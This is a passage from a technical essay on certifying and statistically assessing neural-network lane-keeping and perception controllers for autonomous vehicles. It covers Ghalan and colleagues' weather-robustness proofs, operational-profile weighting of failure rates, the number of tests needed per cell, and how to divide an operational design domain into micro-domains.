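With v = 8.94 metres per second, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, y is about 45.5Δ. It reaches the available 0.668 metres when Δ is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The network outputs steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

All of these quantities can be measured directly except T, the time a steering error persists before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the highway, using the steering error at which laps began to fail, and kept that value for the arterial road. Any match between the proofs and driving on the highway is therefore partly a result of the fit. They report that every highway verdict stays the same over a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times the lower end, which suggests that the highway verdicts do not depend on a precise value of T. They give no such range for the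 arterial road.

The tolerance is also generous, because it lets the disturbance use the entire width available. On the arterial road, the networks already strayed by about 40 centimetres in clear weather. Allowing only the remaining 27 centimetres would shrink the tolerance to about 0.005. The tolerance also falls with the square of the speed. At 65 mph, with the same T, it would be 0.0011, or less than a tenth of a degree of steering, so the results for the highway at 20 mph do not carry over to ordinary highway speeds.

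### Averaging the steering error along the road

The positions are 14 metres apart, and the arterial road has 133 of them. At each position, the verifier bounds how far the disturbance can move the steering from its value on the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues average these deviations along the whole route and call the result the sustained steering bias. They certify a network for a condition if the bias cannot exceed the tolerance in either direction.

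Each position may have a different strength. Ten possible strengths at each of 133 positions would make 10¹³³ combinations, but the verifier does not have to check each one. Because the strengths are independent, the largest possible average deviation is the average of the largest deviations at each position. The calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving one test case in the simulator.

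The researchers had first used the worst single position instead of the average, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly. Some averaging is reasonable because, as with TaxiNet, errors that change sign quickly largely cancel out. But a lap of the arterial road takes over four minutes, and errors that far apart do not cancel out in the car's path. If the network steers too far left in one bend and too far right by the same amount in the next, the average error is zero, but the car may leave the lane in both bends.

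Averaging can hide even errors that are all in one direction. Suppose the steering is off by ten times the tolerance at 10 of the 133 positions and correct everywhere else. The average error is 100/133, or about 0.75, times the tolerance, so the network passes. By the formula above, an error of ten times the tolerance takes the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds. Averaging over short stretches of road would catch this but might also bring back some of the false alarms.

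The proof also covers every strength only at the chosen positions. It does not cover the 14 metres of road between them or a car that has drifted to one side. Yang and Rinard's tiles, by contrast, covered every position within the domain but no change in the weather.

### The 16 test cases

For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear images only and another on all four conditions. Both learned from a larger network, which had learned from a conventional controller. The networks also drove the route during training. Whenever one strayed from the route, the controller supplied the correct steering for the images the network was receiving, and the researchers added those images and steering values to the training data.

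Each network then drove three laps per condition, and any departure from the lane counted as a failure. Because the researchers had made the simulator as repeatable as they could, three laps may not provide much more evidence than one.

| Road | Network trained on | Condition | Kept to the lane | Largest cross-track error | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Clear | yes | 28 cm | trivially |
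| Highway | Clear only | Fog | yes | 40 cm | yes |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | no | over 67 cm | no |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | no | over 67 cm | no |
| Highway | All four | Clear | yes | 12 cm | trivially |
| Highway | All four | Fog | yes | 11 cm | yes |
| Highway | All four | Night | yes | 26 cm | yes |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | yes | 16 cm | yes |
| Arterial | Clear only | Clear | yes | 42 cm | trivially |
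| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | no | over 67 cm | no |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | no | over 67 cm | no |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | no | over 67 cm | no |
| Arterial | All four | Clear | yes | 40 cm | trivially |
| Arterial | All four | Fog | yes | 59 cm | no |
| Arterial | All four | Night | yes | 30 cm | no |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | yes | 67 cm | yes |

The four clear cases do not test the method, because the deviation from the clear image is zero by definition. In the other 12 cases, the verdict matched how the car drove in all six on the highway and in four of the six on the arterial road. None of the five cases with a meaningful certificate ended with the car outside its lane.

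In one of those five cases, the arterial road in low sun, the car strayed 67 centimetres under the network trained on all conditions, which was the full available width. In fog and at night it stayed closer to the centre, but the network received no certificate. The certificate limits only what the disturbance adds to the steering, so it doesn't show in which conditions the car keeps to its lane best.

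### Worst at an intermediate strength

On the highway, no single strength was worse than the full condition. On the arterial road, the network trained only on clear images behaved differently. The table gives its steering bias as a multiple of the tolerance, so anything above 1 is too much:

| Condition | Bias at full strength | Worst single strength | Bias at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
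| Low sun | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.87 |

A calculation for full strength alone would have cleared the network in both conditions. It is easy to see how the steering can be worst in the middle. Suppose the bias is

2s − ReLU(4s − 2).

The bias rises to 1 at s = 0.5, where the second term switches on, and falls back to 0 at s = 1. Tests at both ends would find no bias. In a real network, one group of neurons might react to a fading lane marking, and another might correct the steering only once the fog is thick.

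The driving results don't quite support Ghalan and colleagues' conclusion that the failure lay between the test cases. The car left its lane on every lap, but it drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated bias was within the tolerance, so the network's behavior at a strength of 0.41 or 0.60 cannot explain the failure. More likely, the average did not reflect the real cause, perhaps because errors in opposite directions cancelled or because the car's view changed once it began to drift. The network trained on clear images seems to have failed in the same way on the highway in low sun, where the car left its lane even though the bias stayed within the tolerance at every strength.

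An ordinary test drive in full fog or low sun would also have exposed both arterial failures on the first lap. A network that drives well in clear weather and in full fog but leaves the lane in lighter fog would be a convincing example of failure between test cases. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet run test drives at intermediate strengths of fog or sun. They call their evidence for such failures preliminary and plan to test them.

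The result for fog also depends on the fitted value of T. The bias of 1.01 drops below 1 if T is 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85. The result for low sun is much less sensitive to T and holds for any value above about 1.35 seconds.

### Why two networks that drove cleanly got no certificate

The network trained on all four conditions kept to its lane on the arterial road in fog and at night, but Ghalan and colleagues could not certify it for either. They found actual combinations of strengths that varied by position and pushed the bias to 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and −1.210 times at night, so the failure to certify was not caused by loose bounds. When the strength was the same at every position, the bias stayed within the tolerance.

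In the simulator, each condition is uniform along the road, so a test lap cannot reproduce these combinations. Some are also implausible on a real road. Fog often comes in banks, but a road does not change from day to night and back within 14 metres. These two verdicts are also sensitive to T. At 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time cited in the study, the two biases would be 0.78 and −0.80.

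Checking a narrower set of combinations would be more useful and would require only the bounds already computed for the 16 intervals. For a uniform condition, an engineer could average the bounds over all positions for each interval of strength and take the worst of the 16 averages. For fog that changes gradually, the engineer could let neighbouring positions differ by at most one interval. The reliability map could then have separate entries for uniform fog and for fog banks.

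### What training on all conditions achieved

On the highway, the network trained only on clear images left its lane at night and in low sun. The network trained on all four conditions stayed in its lane in all of them, and Ghalan and colleagues certified it for fog, night and low sun. Its largest error in clear weather was 12 centimetres, compared with 28 for the network trained only on clear images. On the arterial road, the network trained on all four conditions completed three drives that the other network failed, but it received only one certificate.

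Part of the improvement may come from network size, since the networks trained on all conditions have three times as many neurons for the highway, and twice as many for the arterial road, as those trained only on clear images. Training a larger network only on clear images would have shown how much of the gain came from the additional conditions. TaxiNet needed a similar comparison, with a network trained on extra ordinary images.

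A follow-up experiment suggests that success on the arterial road may be hard to repeat. The researchers fixed the plan in advance, then trained 16 more networks on all four conditions, using two widths and eight random seeds per width. The networks drove 83 laps, and none passed. Every network that reached the fog test failed it. The pass criterion was stricter than the one used for the table, so the network listed there might have failed as well. That network could also have come from an unusually lucky seed.

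Even the larger network used as teacher strayed by 47 to 51 centimetres in fog on this road, which is 70 to 77% of the available width. Ghalan and colleagues ruled out network size and image resolution as explanations. They attribute the difficulty to the road itself, whose tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. But the two simulated roads differ in many ways, including their markings and surroundings, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. The comparison does show that certifying a network for fog on one road gives no reason to expect that it can be certified for fog on another.

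### How small the networks are

The four networks each have five layers and between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. The highway networks take a strip of 84 by 28 pixels as input. The arterial-road networks needed a larger image to pass the driving tests, and the larger of the two has almost as many neurons as its teacher (about 107,000). But the teacher has nine layers, and extra depth makes verification harder. For the same number of neurons, deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

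Each network steers along a single route without other traffic. It doesn't brake, choose a lane or recognise pedestrians. A production network that does these things would be larger and probably deeper. CROWN could still compute bounds for it, but they might be too loose to certify anything. Using more intervals would tighten the bounds when only one strength is unknown. But combining fog and darkness, each with its own strength, would require 256 cells per position if each range were split into 16 intervals.

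### Repairing a network along the blend

Ghalan and colleagues suggest that the strengths at which they found the networks weak could help to improve them, but they did not use these to retrain any network. Sotoudeh and Thakur had already tried something similar with their handwritten digits. Their network classified 96.5% of clear digits correctly, but only 19.5% of digits in fog. They took 100 pairs of clear and foggy images and required the network to classify every blend of the two images in each pair correctly.

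Along each line, the network's output consists of straight segments, so correcting the answers at the ends of the segments is enough. There were 16,024 of these points. Changing a weight normally also moves the ends of the segments. To prevent this, Sotoudeh and Thakur use an unchanged copy of the network to determine which neurons are active and a second copy to calculate the output. They then solve a linear program for the smallest change to one layer of the second copy that corrects all the points.

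They compared this with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the same number of random blends:

| Method | Correct in fog | Correct on clear digits |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 19.5% | 96.5% |
| Repair of the second layer | 62.4% | 94.1% |
| Repair of the third layer | 65.5% | 90.6% |
| Fine-tuning, faster learning rate | 57.2% | 65.1% |
| Fine-tuning, slower learning rate | 79.5% | 93.3% |

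Fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate did much better on new foggy digits and lost little accuracy on clear ones, but with a poorly chosen rate the network lost almost a third of its previous ability. Only the repair guarantees a correct answer for every blend on the 100 lines, but that guarantee does not extend to other digits, and the repaired network still misread more than a third of them in fog. A steering network repaired this way would need another full test, including drives in fog that the simulator renders at intermediate densities.

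## Failure rates per cell, weighted by how often each cell occurs

A reliability map shows where a network fails, but not how much each failing cell matters. If the lane camera is wrong in one image out of five at a sun height the car meets for a few minutes a year, other cells may deserve attention first. To compare cells, engineers need the operational profile, which gives the probability of each condition in use.

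Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the profile with the failure rates of the cells. They want to know the probability λ that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. If cell i occurs with probability wᵢ and the classifier errs on a share λᵢ of the inputs in it, then

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ.

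The m cells must cover all inputs without overlapping, so the weights add up to 1. Here is an invented example with three cells:

| Cell | Probability in use | Failure rate | Product | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear weather | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 3% |
| City street, rain | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 30% |
| Car park, low sun | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 67% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00299 | 100% |

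The network fails on about 0.3% of inputs overall, and two thirds of these failures come from the rarest cell.

### Which cell to retrain first

The products can be used to rank the cells for retraining. Halving the failure rate in the car park would reduce the total by a third, while removing every failure on the clear motorway would reduce it by only 3%. The failure rate alone can be misleading. If the network fails 90% of the time in a cell that makes up only 0.01% of use, the product is 0.00009, and the cell adds no more to the total than the motorway does.

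Retraining for the car park can also do more harm than good. If it halves the failure rate there but raises the motorway rate from 0.0001 to 0.0015, the total rises to 0.00325. A test with 300 motorway images would probably show no failures before or after retraining, so common cells need especially thorough tests afterwards.

Ranking cells by failure rate times frequency also does not show how far further training would reduce each cell's failure rate. Bensalem and colleagues point out that part of a classifier's error cannot be trained away, for instance where people disagree about the correct label. A cell with many errors of this kind may rank first and still be a poor choice for more training.

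Failures also differ in how much harm they do. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a traffic light classifier, mistaking red for green is dangerous, while mistaking green for red only delays the car. Wiesbrock uses the usual definition of risk, which multiplies the probability of a failure by its severity. Suppose a failure has a severity of 100 on the motorway, 5 in the city and 1 in the car park, where the car is barely moving. The risks are then 0.009, 0.0045 and 0.002, which reverses the order of the three cells. These severities are guesses, so it makes sense to check whether other plausible values change the order.

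For some groups of cells, the failure limit has to apply to each group separately, whatever its share of the profile, because the average can meet the limit while one group exceeds it. Wiesbrock describes a train that may miss a person on the track in at most one of 100 million cases. A system that misses people with light skin in one of 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in two of 100 million would roughly meet this limit on average if both groups were equally common, even though it misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed.

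### How Zhao and colleagues estimate the numbers

The cells in this model are small regions of the input space, not conditions such as rain. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the model on a task set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a unit square.

Zhao and colleagues choose the cell size so that every point in a cell has the same true label. They rely on an earlier observation that, in image datasets, images with different labels are at least some distance 2r apart. Cells narrower than r should therefore contain only one label. They estimate r at 0.004013 from the distances between differently labelled points in the square, and use cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. A new recording may contain differently labelled points that are closer together, in which case they suggest recalculating r and redrawing the cells.

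The weights come from kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability at each recorded point and adds up the bumps. The width setting was 0.2, or 50 times the side of a cell, so the estimated profile cannot follow sharp changes between neighbouring cells.

The failure rate of a cell is the share of random points in it that the network gets wrong. Counting errors requires a true label, which depends on the recordings in the cell:

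- If all recordings in the cell have the same label, the cell gets that label.
- If the cell contains no recordings, the network classifies random points in it, and the most common answer becomes the label.
- If the cell contains recordings with different labels, Zhao and colleagues set its failure rate to 1.

The rule for empty cells is the weak point. If the network is wrong everywhere in an empty cell, its wrong answer becomes the label, and the estimated failure rate is zero. With two classes, the estimate for an empty cell cannot exceed 50%. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network does better than chance in every cell. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest having people label points there.

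They also tested two other sets of points and two sets of images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs):

| Data | Cells | Error on test set | Average failure rate, all cells equal | Failure rate weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
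| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the main example, weighting raises the failure rate because the network tends to err near the class boundary, which runs through the part of the square where inputs occur most often.

The first three rows also give reason to doubt the method, which assumes that the recordings follow the operational profile. If the test points follow it too, the test-set error is already a direct estimate of λ. But the weighted result is only about a quarter of that error in the main example and a tenth with sparse data. Zhao and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that these networks are robust. The labels of empty cells could also explain the gap, since sparse data leave more cells empty and the gap is smallest with dense data.

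The reported confidence limits need checking as well. For the main example, the upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the reported limit matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure listed as the variance. If that figure is the variance, the limit should be about 0.9%.

### Too many cells for images

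Dividing every pixel value into intervals would create far too many cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, like the one in the broken-marking experiment, to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10. They divide this compressed space into cells and estimate the profile there. To find a cell's failure rate, they sample points from it and test the network on images within a small ball of pixel changes around each corresponding image. The failure rate should be higher than on the test set because the balls include altered images and the decoder may blur details.

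Dividing each of 16 dimensions into only 10 intervals gives 10¹⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues tested only the most probable cells, which by their figures for the time per cell would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. One option is to assume that the network always fails in the untested cells. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, this adds 0.01 to the estimate, which is too much for a target of 0.001. The other option is to assume that the untested cells have the average failure rate of the tested ones, but this could be badly wrong. In the three-cell example, it would leave out the car park, which accounts for two thirds of the failures.

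Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, pick images at random from the dataset and estimate the failure rate in a ball around each one. They then average these rates, weighted by the estimated operational profile. This seems to count the profile twice, because they also assume that the dataset follows the profile, so images from common conditions are already picked more often.

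Suppose the images in the example were sampled in proportion to how often each cell occurs. Of 1,000 images, about 900 would then come from the motorway, 90 from the city and 10 from the car park. A plain average would give the correct failure rate of 0.00299, but weighting each image again by the probability of its cell would give 0.00022. Weights are needed if the developers collected equal numbers of images for every condition, as they often do for training.

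Dong and colleagues also used the estimate to compare networks before and after adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. For a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, the estimated failure rate fell. For a real wheeled robot that recognises five signs, the detector's accuracy score on unchanged images dropped from 0.98 to about 0.81, which a robustness test alone would not have shown. They warn that after such a large drop, the network may be less reliable overall than it was before the training.

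### How many tests a cell needs

If a network fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate in a cell is at most 0.001. A map with 400 cells would need 1.2 million tests. If each test were a 30-second taxiing run, as for TaxiNet, the tests would add up to 417 days of simulated taxiing.

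Proofs can save some of this work. On the first lane-marker map, 218 of 400 cells had a proof, which would leave 182 cells and 546,000 tests. This works only for images that the image generator can produce. A partial proof helps too. If a verifier proves the network correct on 80% of a cell, and inputs are spread evenly over the cell, the failure rate is at most 20%. (Zhao and colleagues write that the failure rate can be set to the proved share, but they must mean the unproved share.)

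The tests must also be independent. A camera recording ten images a second takes 3,000 in five minutes, but they may all show the same road in the same light. They would provide much less evidence than 3,000 images from different days and places.

A test that allows no failures often rejects good networks. A network with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure, so it would be rejected in about 310 of the 400 cells. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that allows some failures and limits the chances of rejecting a good network and of accepting a bad one. With both chances set at 5%, distinguishing a rate of 0.0005 from 0.001 takes about 31,500 tests per cell, or 12.6 million for the map.

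If only the overall failure rate matters, far fewer tests are needed. If engineers draw 3,000 tests from the operational profile and none fails, the overall rate is at most 0.001 at 95% confidence. But these tests can't establish the failure rate of each cell, because each of the 400 cells gets only 7.5 tests on average, and a cell with no failures in that many tests could still have a failure rate of about 33%.

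### Which guarantees are achievable

Bensalem and colleagues argue that statistical claims like these are the best that engineers can achieve for learned components in an open environment. They distinguish them from two stronger kinds of guarantee. A deterministic guarantee rules out failures altogether, which they consider infeasible because nobody can foresee everything in the environment. A probabilistic guarantee states that there are no failures with a certain probability, but they see no practical way to make it tight. A statistical guarantee has the form

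P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

For a cell that passes 3,000 tests, ε is 0.001 and δ is 5%.

The argument is convincing for a camera on public roads. It does not rule out deterministic proofs for embedded networks with few inputs, although their sensors can still fail in ways the input ranges do not cover.

Bensalem and colleagues do not expect a network to reach a useful guarantee on its own, so they add a run-time monitor. It groups recorded values from inside the network into boxes, some where the network was right and some where it was wrong. During operation, the monitor accepts a decision in a good box and rejects one in a bad box. They note that a monitor that rejects every input would be perfectly safe but useless. The guarantee requires estimates of the error rate within each box and the probability that a future input falls into any of the boxes. They leave combining these two estimates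 to future work.

One suggested tool for bounding the error rate in a cell is Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can lie from the true average. With ε at 0.001 and δ at 5%, it requires about 1.5 million samples per cell, even if the network makes no mistakes. The calculation for a test with no failures requires only 3,000, because it uses the fact that none occurred.

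Bensalem and colleagues consider a single error rate for the whole network sufficient only if perception failures are unrelated to failures in other components. Suppose a camera and a radar each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together 0.01% of the time. But if all the failures occur in fog, which is present 10% of the time, each sensor fails 10% of the time in fog. If the failures are otherwise independent, both sensors fail together 1% of the time in fog, or 0.1% of the time overall, ten times the rate without the fog effect. This higher rate can be calculated from the failure rates per cell but not from the two overall rates.

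### A probability model of the whole ODD

So far, the weights have come from recordings, but there may be no recordings of the rarest combinations in an ODD. In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed building the profile from known statistics instead, using a "probabilistically extended ontology", which adds probabilities to the structured list of objects and attributes that describes the ODD.

A classifier's measured accuracy depends on how often each class occurs in the test. If a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, a tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their true shares. Engineers can reuse old tests in the same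 way, as long as the tests include every combination of conditions that matters. They have to recalculate the uncertainty, because a condition that was rare in the old tests may now have a large weight.

The model has the following steps:

1. List the attributes of the ODD and divide each into classes, such as four levels of rainfall.
2. Look up how often each class occurs overall, for instance in weather records.
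3. Describe how attributes depend on each other, either with a rule ("no snow when it is warm") or with a curve, such as the temperature over the course of a day.
4. Let an algorithm find probabilities for the combinations that fit both the overall frequencies and the dependencies.
5. Draw test cases from the result.

Suppose that it snows 4% of the time and is warm 60% of the time. Multiplying these frequencies gives 2.4% for warm, snowy weather. The rule sets this to zero, so all the snow has to fall during the 40% of the time that is cold, which means it snows during 10% of the cold time. The overall frequencies of snow and warm weather stay the same.

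Given a curve, the algorithm keeps the overall frequencies and places the probability as close to the curve as those frequencies allow. The engineer can then add noise so that an unusually cold afternoon remains possible. A conventional network of conditional probabilities would need a table for every attribute that depends on others, and the engineer would have to revise the tables whenever a class was split or merged.

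Wiesbrock's main example is automatic train operation. A track consists of three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. The sections depend on the type of line, and those on high-speed lines tend to be long and nearly straight. The program also samples the weather, signals, crossing roads, a station, a forest and moving cars, then turns each sample into a concrete scene for a simple simulation.

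The overall frequencies of individual conditions leave open how often they occur together. If it rains 10% of the time and is dark 30% of the time, rainy darkness could make up anywhere from 0 to 10% of use. The described dependency and the chosen amount of noise determine the figure the model uses. If the network fails mainly in rainy darkness, the overall failure rate depends directly on this figure, and only recordings can show whether it is right.

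Many of the frequencies in the example are placeholders. For instance, Wiesbrock assumes that the positions of road crossings are evenly distributed and ignores that cars slow down as they approach one. He cites earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models did better than test sets that combine attributes without regard to frequency. The new method has not yet been tested in detail on a real AI system.

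Wiesbrock also uses a different criterion for cell size, under which engineers keep dividing a class until the network is likely to fail equally often throughout each cell. For an ODD, this is more useful than requiring a single true label per cell, because it separates drizzle from heavy rain if the network copes with only one of them. However, engineers do not know the failure rates in advance, and Wiesbrock concedes that dividing classes systematically in this way is hardly possible in practice.

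### When the profile is wrong or changes

The estimate can be far off if the weights are wrong, even when every failure rate is correct. Suppose the share of low sun in the three-cell example rises from 1% to 5% in winter, while the clear motorway falls from 90% to 86%. The overall failure rate then rises almost fourfold, from 0.00299 to 0.01099, although the network has not changed. For a car sold in another country, or to people who mostly drive at dusk, the estimate could be wrong all year.

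Language models show the same effect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports scores of 90.9% and 55.2% for GPT-4o on two reading tests, so its reliability could fall anywhere between them, depending on the assumed mix of the two tasks. The paper applies the same requirement to autonomous vehicles, which need probabilities within the ODD as well as a list of scenarios.

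One option is to treat the profile as uncertain from the start, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does for groups of language models. The paper keeps an interval for the probability of each part of the domain and includes that uncertainty in the final claim. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recorded trips fell into the car park cell. At 95% confidence, the cell's true share lies between about 0.5% and 1.8%, so the overall failure rate in the example lies between about 0.002 and 0.0046. With 1,000 out of 100,000 trips, the range shrinks to between 0.0029 and 0.0031.

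Another reply is to keep counting after the system enters service. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) adds each new input to the count for its part of the domain, but it notes that one system alone updates the profile slowly. If the share of low sun rises to 5%, another 100 trips by one car would add about 5 to the 10 already recorded, raising the estimate only from 1% to 1.4%. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each making 100 trips, would bring it to almost 5%. Dong and colleagues suggest adding a detector for sudden shifts in the profile. All of this requires the car to recognise which cell it is in.

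The logs must also describe failures in enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) argues that reliability claims should be more cautious when details about past failures are missing. Suppose a log records 3 failures in 10,000 trips but not the conditions in which they occurred. The overall failure rate is 0.03%, but if all three happened in the 100 trips with low sun, the rate in low sun is 3%.

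When a vehicle moves to a new area, its makers have to decide how much to rely on evidence from the old one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give failure-free operation in the old area a reduced weight, rather than reusing or discarding all of it. The weight depends on how confident the assessors are that the new area is no worse. They then combine the old evidence with new evidence and choose the most cautious conclusion that fits what the assessors know. The result still depends on the assessors' confidence, which is hard to justify if the new area has weather that the old one lacked.

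Engineers can avoid most of this dependence by setting a limit for every cell. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so if the failure rate is at most 0.001 in each cell, it is at most 0.001 overall, whatever the weights. This requires the 1.2 million tests for 400 cells. For 95% confidence that the limit holds in all cells at once, each cell needs about 9,000 tests without a failure, or 3.6 million in total. The mix of conditions within a cell can still change. If a cell for rain contains mostly drizzle during the tests and mostly downpours a year later, its measured failure rate no longer applies.

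## Micro-domains for road vehicles: how finely to divide and how to recognise a cell while driving

A failure limit for each cell is useful only if the cell is narrow enough for one limit to fit all the conditions in it, and if the car can identify which cell it is in. For example, a car that misclassifies a snow-covered road as dry applies the wrong limit.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) proposed dividing a road vehicle's ODD into micro-ODDs, each with exact limits on the conditions that matter for safety. Engineers prove that the vehicle is safe inside each micro-ODD, but it remains uncertain whether the vehicle has selected the one that matches the road it is on.

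Their main example is the distance a car must keep from the car in front, calculated with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with formulas from mechanics. In the usual case, the required distance is the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake plus the difference between the two cars' braking distances. Prebet and colleagues' condition for highway driving also uses this difference.

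Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to react and, in the worst case, is still accelerating during that time, so it covers 12.9 metres and reaches 26.5 metres per second. If it can brake with at least 0.6 g (0.6 times the acceleration of gravity), it needs another 59.5 metres to stop. The car in front, braking at 1 g, stops in 31.9 metres. The required distance is therefore 12.9 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres.

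Koopman and colleagues calculated this distance for 42 combinations of braking ability, using the worst case in each. Some of the results are:

| Braking of the car in front | Own braking 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | Own braking 0.3–0.4 g | Own braking 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 m | 68.2 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
| over 1 g | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

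If the whole ODD were a single cell, the car would have to stay 727 metres behind the car in front even on a dry summer day.

The table also shows when a division is worth making. Merging the first two rows would add 32 metres to the distance on ice, where the car already needs over 660 metres, but on a good road it would raise the distance from 8.8 to 40.5 metres, which drivers would notice. Koopman and colleagues recommend splitting a micro-ODD only if this allows a substantially shorter distance in a common situation. The car must also be able to observe the difference, and conditions must stay stable for long enough. Rare situations can share one large, cautious micro-ODD, which saves engineering work.

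### How many conditions there are to combine

Braking ability is one of many factors that vary. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists factors a team should consider when validating a self-driving car, grouped along four axes: the ODD, the objects and events the car must respond to, the car's own manoeuvres, and faults. Examples include blue stop signs, street festivals, a tanker half filled with liquid, and smashed insects on a sensor.

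They argue that, in principle, a team must deal with every combination across the four axes, either by declaring it outside the intended operation or by making sure the car handles it. They don't answer the question in their title with a number, but their lists have 50 entries, most of which cover several factors. Even if each entry could take only two values, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations.

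Ignoring unlikely combinations is risky because, as Koopman and Fratrik point out, unlikely things happen often in a large fleet. If one car meets a certain combination once in 10 million kilometres, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 50 kilometres a day will meet it about every 20 days. A narrow ODD helps more than ignoring unlikely combinations, because a shuttle on a private campus never meets most of the items on the lists.

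A common compromise is pairwise testing, in which every pair of values must occur together in at least one test. Fifty factors with two values each give 4,900 such pairs, and a single test covers 1,225 of them, so a few well-chosen tests are enough. However, these tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet road and worn markings.

### Splitting a cell when its tests disagree

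Nobody can know in advance which of these distinctions matter to a particular network. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) therefore starts with a coarse division based on expert judgement and refines it when tests contradict it.

Experts choose categories, such as time of day, and divide each into elements, such as day and night. A cell is one combination of elements. An evaluation function gives each test a result, for instance whether the detector was right. The cells are "believed equivalence classes" as long as all tests in the same cell have the same result. A cell in which the detector always fails also qualifies, because the results only have to agree.

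Their example is a network that detects a vehicle ahead. The two categories are time (day or night) and front vehicle (present or absent), which makes four cells. Suppose that all tests so far agree within each cell. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A new daytime image shows a white trailer in heavy snow, and the network misses it.
2. The image belongs to the cell "day, vehicle present", where the network has detected every vehicle so far. The results now disagree.
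3. The engineers decide whether to change the network or the cells. If they change the network, it must detect the trailer, and the four cells can stay.
4. If they change the cells, they can add a category for snow, which doubles the number of cells to eight. They can also cut "vehicle present" into white and other vehicles. With both changes there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 cells.
5. They check that the new division separates the trailer from every test with a different result. If earlier tests included dark cars that the network detected in snow, the snow category alone would not be enough.
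6. They look for pairs of values that no test covers any more, such as white vehicles at night, and add tests for them.

Cheng and Yan suggest changing the cells when the network is implemented correctly, but that description hardly fits a detector that misses a trailer. Splitting the cell records the failure more precisely but does not fix it, so developers still have to retrain the network for the new cell or remove that cell from the ODD.

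Requiring all tests in a cell to have the same result is also too strict for most perception networks. If a network fails on 3% of the images in a cell for no visible reason, engineers would have to keep splitting the cell until every failure had its own. The map would then be consistent with every test but useless for predicting the next failure. Cheng and Yan try to prevent this by keeping every cut a minimum distance from the tests. Wiesbrock's criterion, an even failure rate throughout a cell, avoids the problem by allowing a cell to contain both successes and failures.

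### What the splits produced in an experiment

Cheng and Yan automated the cuts for two networks that take measured quantities instead of images. One keeps a car in its lane, using six inputs such as sideways speed and the previous steering angle. The evaluation function sorted its steering output into five classes, from strong left to strong right. Each input started as a single interval, and the program cut one whenever two tests in the same cell had outputs in different classes. The last column multiplies the numbers of intervals:

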